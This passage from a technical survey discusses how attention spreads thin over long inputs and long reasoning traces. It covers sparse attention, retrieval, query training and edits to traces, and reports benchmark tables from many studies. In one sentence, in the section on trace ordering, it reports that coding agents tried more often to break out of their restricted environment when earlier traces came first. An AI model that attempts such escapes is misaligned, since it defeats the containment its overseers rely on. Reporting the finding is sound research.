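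Fan and Tan prove that, in a simplified model, the share a head is bound to lose grows with the length of the input if the number of tokens it keeps grows more slowly, for example in proportion to the square root of the length. The model assumes that scores are independent draws from one distribution. Attention in real models is much more concentrated, so the actual loss is smaller than this suggests and depends heavily on how the head chooses its tokens. In GPT-2, an older small model, keeping 32 of 1,024 tokens had these effects:

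| Tokens kept | Attention weight discarded |
|---|---|
| The 32 with the highest weights | 20% |
| A window of 32 neighbouring tokens | 63% |
| 32 at random | 97% |

The 20% is a best case, because finding the 32 highest weights requires computing all the scores. An indexer only estimates them.

The discarded share also doesn't show whether the evidence was lost, because it only measures how closely selective attention imitates full attention. A head can discard a weak signal that gets 0.5% of the attention and still keep 99.5% of the weight. But discarding 20% of the weight could improve the output if all of that weight was on irrelevant words.

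Evidence usually has more than one chance to be selected, because each selecting layer selects again for every token the model processes. This helps less if the layers share a weakness. For example, if none of the indexers connects Dresden with the Semper Opera House, they may all leave out the same sentence.

### A hundred million tokens, or ten thousand similar documents

*MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to whole documents. Its model, Memory Sparse Attention, is based on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model averages the keys and values in each stretch of 64 tokens and compares the question with every average. Each document gets the score of its best-matching stretch, and the 16 highest-scoring documents enter the softmax. Only the upper half of the layers selects documents, because the researchers found that lower layers do not represent meaning well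 enough to choose. Position numbers restart in every document, and part of the training directly rewards the model for selecting the right documents.

The model then writes the identifiers of the documents it selects, and the system adds their full text to the question. The full text is needed because the averaged keys and values are good enough for locating documents but not for answering the question. In a version trained only on shorter inputs, leaving out the full text lowered the average grade on four sets of questions from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5.

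Chen and colleagues report that the model's performance on MS MARCO questions falls by less than 9% as the input grows from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. On RULER's hidden-item tasks, its accuracy fell from 98.8% at 32,000 tokens to 94.8% at a million. At that length, the unmodified Qwen3 model scored 24.7%.

The same model did far worse when Gollapudi and colleagues tested it on their collections of up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens) with many hard distractors. The table shows how often each system picked the right document.

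| Questions and system | 500 documents | 2,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Memory Sparse Attention | 93.8% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| MS MARCO, standard retriever | 95.5% | 52.8% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA, Memory Sparse Attention | 97.0% | 90.8% | 75.5% |
| HotpotQA, standard retriever | 99.0% | 92.2% | 79.5% |

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because the tests differed. Chen and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, so a correct answer counted even if it came from a different document. Gollapudi and colleagues accepted only one document per question, and their collections contained many more documents similar to the correct one in proportion to their length. Much of a 100-million-token collection may be easy to rule out, while a few dozen similar documents can mislead the model in a 1-million-token collection.

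The retriever declines similarly, which suggests, as with BlockSearch, that most of the loss on MS MARCO comes from similar documents being hard to tell apart. Memory Sparse Attention largely avoids dilution and unfamiliar positions, but this doesn't make the right document score higher than a similar but wrong one.

### Searching first, or splitting the input

The simplest way to avoid dilution is to give the model less text. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a separate search system picks a few passages and the model reads only those. Chen and colleagues tested this with the same Qwen3 model, giving it the top one, five or ten search results. The table shows the average grade out of 5.

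| Question set | 1 result | 5 results | 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.45 | 3.37 | 3.30 |
| DuReader | 3.73 | 3.58 | 3.59 |
| HotpotQA | 2.25 | 3.58 | 3.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.07 | 3.06 | 3.14 |

On the first two sets, a single passage is often enough to answer the question, and extra results lowered the grade slightly. The extra results are probably competing text, because the search system chose them for their similarity to the question. However, grades on MS MARCO and another set, TriviaQA, rose slightly with more results. Questions in the last two sets require information from several documents, so one result was rarely enough.

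A single search can miss a document whose relevance depends on information in another document. Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born. The director's biography may give the birthplace without mentioning the film, so it looks irrelevant until the model has found the director's name elsewhere. Memory Sparse Attention handles this by adding the first documents it finds to the question and searching again. Limiting it to one search lowered its grade on HotpotQA from 4.02 to 3.25, but hardly changed its grades on the three other sets tested. Sharper attention could not have prevented the loss on HotpotQA, because the question alone did not contain the clue needed to recognise the second document.

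*Recursive Language Models*, a 2025 proposal by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, gives the model more control over the search. It stores the long input outside the context window as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search or split the text, and can call itself on the pieces. Each call then has a short input, much as in the recitation remedy, but the model doesn't have to read the whole text first.

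Splitting a million tokens into 100 pieces of 10,000 lowers the worst-case score margin that the evidence needs to get half the attention from 13.8 to 9.2. But the results from different pieces still compete with each other. If the evidence is in one piece and each of the other 99 calls has a 2% chance of reporting something irrelevant as evidence, the model gets about two false reports on average and still has to select the correct report.

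*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* keeps the whole input available but lets the model specify which parts to attend to, and a mask hides the rest. With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's indexer scanned 46% as many positions at each step as usual. The model still has to identify the relevant parts before the mask is applied.

Splitting works well when each piece can be judged separately, as in counting positive reviews, but badly when something is relevant only in comparison with another piece. If a payment appears in the third piece of a bank log and again in the seventy-first, each entry looks normal on its own. To catch the duplicate, the model would have to carry every payment forward or write code that checks them all for exact matches. Code can easily match identical entries, but it can't easily match a line in a ledger with a remark in an email.

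## Whether thinking longer recovers a buried signal

A model can also spend more computation on a long input by thinking, that is, by writing a reasoning trace before it answers. For every token of the trace, the model searches the input again with the same weights and attention formula. Bansal and colleagues argue that these extra searches fail for the same reason as the first. Most other results, including some of their own, show that thinking helps with long inputs, although it has limits that a longer trace does not remove.

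### One bug in ten thousand lines

Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks in which the evidence stays the same while the text around it grows. In the first, they put a one-line bug into the code of OLMo, an open language model, and described the bug's symptoms, such as attention scores that grow without limit during training. The Qwen3 models had to identify the faulty line among 5 to 10,000 lines of code. The second task was the bank log with one faulty entry. The models' reasoning traces could be up to about 8,000 tokens long.

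Thinking raised accuracy on short inputs, but on the longest ones it was hardly more accurate than answering directly. With thinking, Qwen3-4B identified 36% of the faults in logs of 512 tokens, 6% in logs of 2,536 and 1% in logs of 9,560. On the code, its accuracy fell from 50% at 512 tokens to 10% at 10,000.

The logs are a hard test of thinking because nothing marks the faulty entry, so a reliable method has to check the entries one by one. A log of 9,560 tokens is longer than the longest trace the model could write, so the model could not have copied it all out. But the limit on trace length cannot explain the drop at 2,536 tokens, where the whole log would have fitted into the trace.

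### How much evidence a written token can carry

Bansal and colleagues explain the failures with a bound on each token $t$ of the trace. Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight that a head gives the evidence when it processes this token, $v_*$ the value vector of the evidence, and $o_t$ the head's output. For any direction $u$ in which one measures the output,

$$u\cdot o_t\;\le\;\alpha_t\,(u\cdot v_*)+(1-\alpha_t)\max_{j\ne *}\,(u\cdot v_j)$$

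Each token the model writes can receive no more of the evidence than the share of attention it gives that evidence. If the evidence has a value of 10, all other values are 0 and the attention weight on the evidence is 2%, the head passes on at most 0.2. Since the margin the evidence needs grows with the logarithm of the input length, the researchers conclude that generating more tokens with the same model weights cannot restore the lost signal.

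The inequality holds for every token in every transformer, including models that find the evidence, because the output is a weighted average. The conclusion therefore also requires $\alpha_t$ to stay small for every token of the trace. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this by making an exception for traces in which some token attends to the evidence.

One such token may be enough, because later tokens can copy the evidence from it. Its value vector then counts among the "other" values on the right of the inequality. If each written token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the evidence, a trace of 1,000 tokens would find it 63% of the time, and one of 8,000 tokens almost always. But real searches are not independent, because the same weights compare their queries with the same keys. A head that cannot distinguish a faulty entry from a correct one will miss it every time.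 So the dispute is about whether the trace produces better queries than the original one.

The bound also covers only one layer, and it does not rule out that tokens within the input pass the evidence along.

### Training the queries on the input

If the queries are the problem, one can change them directly, as Bansal and colleagues do with *query-only test-time training*. This method briefly trains the model on an input before the model answers questions about it.

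1. The model reads the input once and stores all keys and values.
2. The method picks a random stretch of 128 tokens from the input and measures how well the model predicts each next token in it.
3. It adjusts the query matrices to improve these predictions, and leaves all other weights and the stored keys and values alone.
4. It repeats the last two steps 32 times, after which the model answers.

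The researchers estimate that this takes about as much computation as writing 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The table compares the two uses of that computation in Qwen3-4B. "Attention" in the table means the average share of attention that falls on the evidence.

| Task and input length | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: attention | Query training: accuracy | Query training: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
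| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36.0% | 46% | 28.0% | 42% |
| Bank log, 2,536 tokens | 6.0% | 22% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Bank log, 9,560 tokens | 1.0% | 4% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Code, 512 tokens | 50.0% | 64% | 45.7% | 58% |
| Code, 2,050 tokens | 21.6% | 38% | 41.6% | 51% |
| Code, 10,000 tokens | 10.0% | 12% | 20.2% | 35% |

Query training did worse than thinking on the shortest inputs and better on all the others. The attention shares are averages over all heads. They are surprisingly high, given how few heads in other models search the input, so the trend is more informative than the level. In the longest logs, the trained model still missed more than nine in ten faults, although a quarter of its attention was on the evidence. Attending to an entry is apparently not enough if the model doesn't also detect that the sum is wrong.

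The theorem that accompanies the method is about lowering the loss $-\log\alpha_*$, where $\alpha_*$ is the weight of the evidence. Each small step moves the query towards the key of the evidence and away from the average key, which raises $\alpha_*$. The step is largest when attention is most spread out. But computing this loss requires knowing which token is the evidence. In practice, the method trains on predicting random stretches of text, and the theorem does not show that this has the same effect.

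Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts and code, and 14.1 points on ZeroScrolls, which includes summaries and questions about documents. These gains are over answering directly. Compared with thinking, query training gained 6.1 and 8.6 points. The average scores on LongBench-v2 also show how much thinking itself helped:

| Model | Direct answer | Thinking | Query training |
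|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 42.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 60.5% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the smallest model could barely use these texts without query training. The benefit of thinking rises with model size, from 1 point to nearly 15. This is evidence against the claim that thinking fails on long inputs, and suggests that the smaller models wrote poor reasoning traces.

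### A new query with every token

A reasoning trace can turn a hard search into an easy one. Suppose a model is asked which character cannot eat brandade, and the relevant sentence in the input says that one character is vegan. The model may first write that brandade contains fish, then write the question of who avoids fish. The queries of these new tokens match the sentence about the vegan much more closely than those of the original question did, so that sentence's attention score rises even though the model's weights have not changed.

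Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed such a change of queries inside models in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered up to 20 short records about cities through essays and asked how many there were. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, its retrieval heads spread their attention over nearly all the records at once. When it thought first, it listed the records one by one, and just before it wrote each item, certain heads attended mainly to the record it was about to list. Switching off these heads raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads in the same layers.

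Once the list was complete, the model no longer needed the original evidence. Blanking out the records in the input left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 97%, while blanking out the trace lowered it to 1%. A low attention weight between the answer and the original evidence is therefore harmless if the model has already copied the evidence into the trace.

Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 points across 12 pairs of thinking and non-thinking models, averaged over all record counts and lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Only some models kept this benefit in longer inputs. The table shows accuracy with five records.

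| Model | 1,000 tokens, direct | 1,000 tokens, thinking | 20,000 tokens, direct | 20,000 tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 46.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |

Gemma fits the pattern that Bansal and colleagues describe, with the benefit of thinking falling from 63 points to 10 on the longer input. Thinking helped the other two models more on the longer input. All three models still did worse at 20,000 tokens than at 1,000, because each step of the list requires a search that can fail. These searches are fairly easy, since the question names the kind of record to look for.

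Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used a simpler task to estimate how much each position in the input influences the answer. Seven models saw 20 to 60 letters, one per message, and had to say which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, their answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were close to guesses. When they thought first, all positions influenced the answer almost equally, as they should.

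The final token's attention to the original letters hardly changed, however, and in both modes fell mostly on the first and last ones. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, and the final token attended to these counts. They didn't alter the counts to see whether the answer changed, so the experiment that blanked out the trace is stronger evidence of cause. They also tested only short sequences and fairly small models, but the traces still grew markedly longer as the number of letters rose, so the method needs more computation for longer inputs.

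### Thinking on and off at a million tokens

The *DeepSeek-V4* report gives results for the same models with thinking off and at two levels of thinking effort, on inputs of up to a million tokens. The tests include MRCR, which uses near-identical passages, and CorpusQA, whose questions DeepSeek considers closer to real use.

| Model and test | No thinking | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
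| V4-Flash, MRCR | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| V4-Pro, MRCR | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| V4-Flash, CorpusQA | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro, CorpusQA | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |

These inputs are about a hundred times longer than the longest bank logs, and thinking nearly doubles the MRCR scores. The model can list the matching requests in order in its trace before it copies the right passage. The indexer can also select a passage during the trace that it left out when the model read the question. Raising the thinking effort from high to maximum added much less, which does resemble the diminishing returns in the experiments with small Qwen3 models.

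Results on real documents are similar. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Thinking raised the average score of Claude 4 Sonnet from 56.1 to 69.9 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 51.7 to 67.8. Llama 3.1 405B, which was not specially trained to reason, improved only from 40.1 to 40.7 when prompted to think step by step. Reasoning traces therefore seem to help mainly when the model has learned to write useful ones.

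Claude gained 15 points on the easiest questions and only 4 on the hardest. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They put a question in the hardest group if at most one of five strong models could answer it, and Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the five.

These averages combine all input lengths, so they don't show whether thinking helps less on longer texts. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) compares larger and smaller inputs for the same questions, using models that read pages as images. Thinking added 5.2 and 6.4 points for two models when they received the whole document, and 4.1 and 2.0 points when they received only preselected pages. The 2.0-point gain could be due to chance. If thinking could not recover buried evidence, one would expect it to help less with the whole document, but it helped more. The study attributes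 this to the extra searching that a whole document requires during reasoning.

### The text was read before the trace existed

A reasoning trace can change the model's later queries, but not the keys and values of the input, which the model computed before it began reasoning.

*Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) uses a small calculation to show why this order could matter. Suppose a text lists moves between four places and the question is where a traveller ends up. A reader who knows the starting place from the beginning only has to remember the traveller's current place, which takes 2 bits. A reader who learns it at the end must remember where each of the four possible starts would lead, which can take 8 bits. In general, a reader who needs $b$ bits in the first case may need up to $b\,2^b$ in the second. Transformers have far more memory than this because they store keys and values for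 every token, so the calculation does not predict how large the effect is.

In the experiment, a model reasoned about each problem five times and then received the five traces together with the original text. In the GraphWalks "parents" task, the model must list all names that link to a given name. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Pro got the complete answer right on this task at 256,000 tokens.

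| Order of the input | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Text, question | 29.2% |
| Text, traces, question | 43.0% |
| Traces, question, without the text | 43.8% |
| Text and question, both repeated | 50.0% |
| Question, text, question | 53.0% |
| Traces, text, question | 81.8% |
| Traces from other problems, text, question | 14.2% |

When the traces came after the text, the model did no better than with the traces alone. Its score nearly doubled when they came before the text. Just stating the question before the text also helped a great deal, because the model could then use the name it was searching for when representing each link.

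Putting the traces first beat putting them last in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models and three tests, but the size of the advantage varied. On questions about a long novel, putting them first added only 1 or 2 points, while having traces at all added 11 to 22. The method also requires reading the whole input a second time. Zou and Tang warn that in later work on coding agents, models tried to break out of their restricted environment more often when their earlier traces came first. They suspect the method can amplify risky ideas in the traces.

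### Evidence that arrives too late

A reasoning trace that missed the evidence can make matters worse by committing the model to a wrong conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tested this by changing the evidence before or after the model wrote its trace. The texts were short, with two to four relevant paragraphs among at most twenty, so the results concern the role of the trace, not input length.

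Removing the irrelevant paragraphs helped more when it happened before the model started reasoning. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B gave the exact answer 35.0% of the time with all the paragraphs, 39.5% when the researchers removed the irrelevant ones only after the model had finished reasoning, and 47.0% when they removed them before it started.

They also made the text directly contradict the model's earlier reasoning trace. For example, a model might read that Jimmy Fallon was born in one city and write a trace saying so. The researchers then changed the city in the text. When the model had to answer straight from the old trace, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B followed the current text instead.

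| How the model answers | Follows the current text |
|---|---|
| Straight from the old trace | 14.1% |
| The same, with an instruction to check the trace against the text | 12.9% |
| In a separate request that contains the trace, then the text | 60.1% |
| After reasoning afresh, with the trace as possibly outdated notes | 86.6% |

The model could not act on the instruction to check, because it had to answer without further thinking. In ordinary use, a model can still notice its mistake during the trace. The order of the input again made a large difference. When the separate request listed the text first and the trace last, Qwen3-14B followed the text 31 points less often.

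The last line of a reasoning trace has most of the trace's influence on the answer. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with the full trace. This helps when the conclusion is right, because the answer then depends on a few nearby tokens and hardly at all on the long input. But when the search has failed, relying on the last line leads the model to overlook evidence in the input. Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b reason from distractors alone and then supplied the right paragraphs. The model corrected 4.1% of its errors when it answered from the old trace, and 49.8% when it wrote a new trace from the right paragraphs.

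### Longer inputs, shorter traces

A model that could recover the evidence by thinking may still stop too soon. Rodionov and colleagues, whose tests with Shakespeare's plays showed that unrelated text makes models check their work less, also measured how much such text shortens their reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and much longer texts halved them. With thinking switched off, the model's answers became only 19% shorter.

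Shorter traces do not always mean worse answers. The largest reduction in length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But that question was short and self-contained, whereas checking a bank log takes more reasoning as the log gets longer.

It is not clear how these tendencies combine in a search. In the letter-counting task, traces grew with the number of letters, so models can adjust their effort to the amount of evidence. A log with one faulty entry contains many entries to check, but it also resembles a long stretch of irrelevant text. Asking models to take more care may not solve the problem, since Rodionov and colleagues found that prompts and additional training had only a limited effect. When they forced models to check their work again, how much the checks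 helped still depended on whether the unrelated text was present.

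## When the reasoning trace itself becomes the long input

A short question can also produce a long input, because a reasoning trace may grow to 30,000 tokens of earlier results, abandoned attempts and mistakes. Writing steps down turns a hard computation into many easy ones, but the model must find the inputs for each step in a growing text full of near-copies of them.

### A variable that changes a hundred times

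Suppose a model must give the value of x after 100 instructions such as "add 7" or "subtract 3". To answer directly, it has to combine all 100 numbers within a fixed number of layers. If it writes down the new value after every instruction, each step is one addition or subtraction that uses only the next instruction and the latest value of x.

By the last step, the trace contains 99 lines such as "x = 41", and only the newest is still true. An attention head that gives them all the same score puts about 1% of its attention on the right one. If a line's score instead drops by $r$ for every line further back, the newest line gets a share of about $1-e^{-r}$, which is 10% for $r=0.1$, 63% for $r=1$ and 95% for $r=3$. This share hardly depends on the length of the trace, so a preference for recent text works well as long as x changes on every line. But if the trace turns to other variables for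 20 lines, then with $r=1$ the line with the value of x starts 20 points behind the newest line, which is more than the widest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in any head of Gemma 2B (14.78).

### Which written steps carry over to longer problems

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* identifies two obstacles to length generalisation in reasoning traces: finding the last occurrence of something and repeatedly copying arbitrary text. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer with a trace can in principle carry out any computation. The paper proves that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the C-RASP theory can guarantee generalisation to longer traces only for problems in the class TC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that compare counts. Transformers without a trace are also limited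 to this class.

Two changes to the way the model writes its trace remove the obstacles. A *signpost* is a unique marker beside each item that the model can use to find it. A *value-change record* is written only when a value changes, and gives the old and new values. The model can then work out the current value by counting the changes. If a switch starts off, and the trace records two changes to "on" and one to "off", the switch is on, whatever the order of the lines. The researchers prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, a transformer can learn to carry out any computation at any length under an idealised form of learning. Counting is harder with real attention because it takes an average. After 501 changes to "on" and 500 to "off", the answer depends on a difference of 0.1% in that average.

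The researchers also trained small models on sequences of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, models with an ordinary trace failed on the longer sequences, while those with value-change records succeeded at twice the training length. When models had to track the order of five objects as they swapped places, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value-change records helped further. These results come from the best three training runs, chosen partly by performance on longer sequences, so a typical run may do worse.

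A longer reasoning trace does not always make a model more accurate. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), models had to work out where characters in a story believed an object was. Models that wrote out everyone's beliefs after each event were right 86.6% of the time, with a median trace of 852 tokens. Models that narrated the story were right 43.8% of the time, with a median of 648 tokens, and models that wrote only the key sentences were right 69.4% of the time, with a median of 38. As models wrote out the beliefs less often, accuracy fell until it was no better than without any reasoning.

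### Sixty-four unrelated multiplications

The strongest evidence that a growing trace can reduce accuracy comes from a task in which each problem can be solved without the earlier text. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 64 multiplications of a three-digit number by a two-digit number, to be solved in order in a single trace. The model's accuracy fell steadily to below 5% on the last problems, although these were no harder than the first.

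The researchers then cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the original question and the last 256 tokens. Accuracy stayed above 60% throughout the list and rose overall from 46.9% to 74.0%. The growing trace therefore caused much of the decline. But the researchers counted any problem without an answer after 49,152 tokens as wrong, so the lost accuracy may reflect the model losing its place, stopping early or repeating itself, rather than becoming worse at multiplying.

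### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In most long computations, later steps depend on earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing any reasoning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

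Small errors add up even at a constant rate, as in counting hundreds of reviews. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. But the accuracy of single steps also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length itself reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further at the same length.

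Increasing model size largely fixed the drop in accuracy from length alone, but not the drop from earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse as the history contained more errors. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

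Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the conversation did not retain the reasoning traces from previous turns, and the new traces did not refer back to the old answers. The result shows that fresh reasoning can protect a model from its earlier wrong answers, but not that a model is unaffected by mistakes in the trace it is still writing.

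Reasoning also increased the number of additions that models could complete in one turn. None of the models tested could reliably handle more than six without it. When the models reasoned, GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and the model never corrected them, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 9,800 steps. A long trace can evidently be very reliable when each step is simple.

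Newer models still decline on harder sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each stage must trigger the next. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the coding tool Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-sequence level at 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra declined least in Codex. More stages also make a scene harder to design, so these results don't isolate the effect of a long trace.

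### A counter, a sum and a list of old codes

A model can fail at one part of a long task while still doing the rest correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. For each record, it had to write the number of records processed so far and the sum of two numbers. If the record's code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum.

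The count was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, but it depended on the previous line. When Serval raised one of the model's own counts by 10, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run but had no detectable effect on the sums.

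Recognising duplicates became less reliable as old codes accumulated. The model wrongly reported 1 of 3,860 new codes as a duplicate before step 200, and 39 of 3,740 afterwards. This is consistent with a new code being more likely to resemble an old one when there are more old codes. But the number of codes, the length of the text and the number of steps all grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

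*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes growing errors to attention gradually losing track of the model's own steps. Its calculations for GPT-4o assume that the model can usefully track about 150 steps. The paper estimates error rates from overall accuracy instead of measuring them when all earlier steps are correct, so fading attention is a possible explanation that it does not measure directly.

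### Hard questions and long traces

Comparing long traces with short ones is misleading because models write more on questions they are more likely to get wrong. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sorted traces by length and found that accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for every additional 512 tokens. Yet only about 2% to 4% of the traces had the right answer early and a wrong one at the end, so most long traces that ended with a wrong answer had not reached the right one earlier.

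Newer models show the same pattern. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices whose consequences appear only later in a long task. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the longest traces on the group of questions with the lowest accuracy. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by only -0.2 points for Sol and +2.2 points for Luna, so the long traces were mainly a sign of hard questions.

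Models also differ in how much they write. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 20,000 tokens on logical proofs, however deep the proof was, while Qwen3.5 wrote more as proofs got deeper, without necessarily reasoning better. Raising the token limit does not always produce a longer trace either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens for GPT-5.1, and the model used an average of 116 to 118 tokens at each limit.

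Comparing several traces for the same question removes differences between questions. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten models on mathematics and science. For most models, shorter traces for the same question were more often right. The best predictor of correctness was the share of steps in abandoned attempts, and a higher share was linked to wrong answers in all ten models. These results still do not establish that length causes errors, because a bad start can make a trace both long and wrong.

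Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired traces that followed the same plan for the same question, where the longer trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. In Qwen3-4B, longer traces tended to be less accurate before this matching (a correlation of -0.252), but the link nearly vanished after it. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer traces were only 0.5 points less accurate on the mathematics problems in MATH-500. In a group of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the longer traces were 1.9 points more accurate.

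The content of the extra text explained the results better than its length did. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference to whether the longer trace won, but checking a result was linked to success in both the DeepSeek group and the other reasoning models. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces in shorter and longer forms, with all numbers hidden. The longer prose improved accuracy, but meaningless filler of the same length did not.

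These findings do not rule out that long traces contribute to errors. When two traces follow the same plan, it is unlikely that only one contains a long failed attempt, the kind of text that Feng and colleagues found most closely linked to errors. Any harm that appears only in much longer traces could also go unnoticed.

### Cutting out failed attempts

Editing a trace is a more direct test. Feng and colleagues took 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b that ended in wrong answers to mathematics problems. They used another model to locate the failed attempts, then cut each trace after the first or last one. The original model continued each trace eight times, with the failed attempt in place, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

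| Model and failed attempt | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The question and the earlier reasoning were the same, so the failed attempt must have made success less likely, even though the model had already abandoned it. In three of the four cases, replacing the attempt with a summary brought most of the benefit, so the damage came largely from the attempt's full text rather than from the information about what had been tried. The exception was the first failed attempt of gpt-oss-120b, where the summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points.

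The size of the effect probably does not apply to traces in general, because the researchers edited only traces that had ended badly, so the deleted attempts were likely to be more harmful than average. Deletion also shortens the trace while removing misleading content, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It shows that failed attempts can bias later reasoning, but it did not measure attention, and dilution is only one possible mechanism.

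A model can sometimes recover from an error without any edit to its reasoning trace. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that when a small model worked on competition mathematics, errors often appeared early in its traces and later steps were consistent with them. Yet the model could sometimes still reach the right answer when it generated a new continuation from the same point.

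### Attention to an image

In models that reason about images, the trace adds text tokens while the number of image tokens stays the same, so dilution should reduce the image's share of attention. If the image starts with 25% of the attention and the text doubles in length with similar scores, the image's share falls to 14%. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue on this basis that long traces weaken a model's use of the image. They found that text tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B had attention scores about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average, but they did not measure how the image's share changes as a trace grows.

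*GeoReason* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) measured the share of attention given to an image with and without a reasoning trace. The model receives a satellite or aerial image and an instruction, and ends its answer with a special token that another network uses to outline the target. In the last four layers, this token gave 24.6% of its attention to the image when the model answered directly and 21.2% when it reasoned first, a drop of about one-seventh. In a revised model with a second special token in the prompt, before the reasoning, the final token's share was 24.5%. The revised model's training also differed in other ways, so the extra token may not account for the whole recovery.

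Another remedy is to consult the image again. The system in *Look on Demand* lets a language model query a separate vision model while it reasons. It answered 45.7% of questions correctly on a test of reasoning about images, compared with 40.0% when it could query the vision model only once and 40.1% when it had to plan all its queries in advance. The advantage may come from better queries as the reasoning develops, rather than from restoring lost attention.

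### Repetition in very long traces

Some very long traces contain little new reasoning. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, counted how often sequences of four tokens recurred. If a sequence $g$ occurs $c_g$ times, the repetition score is

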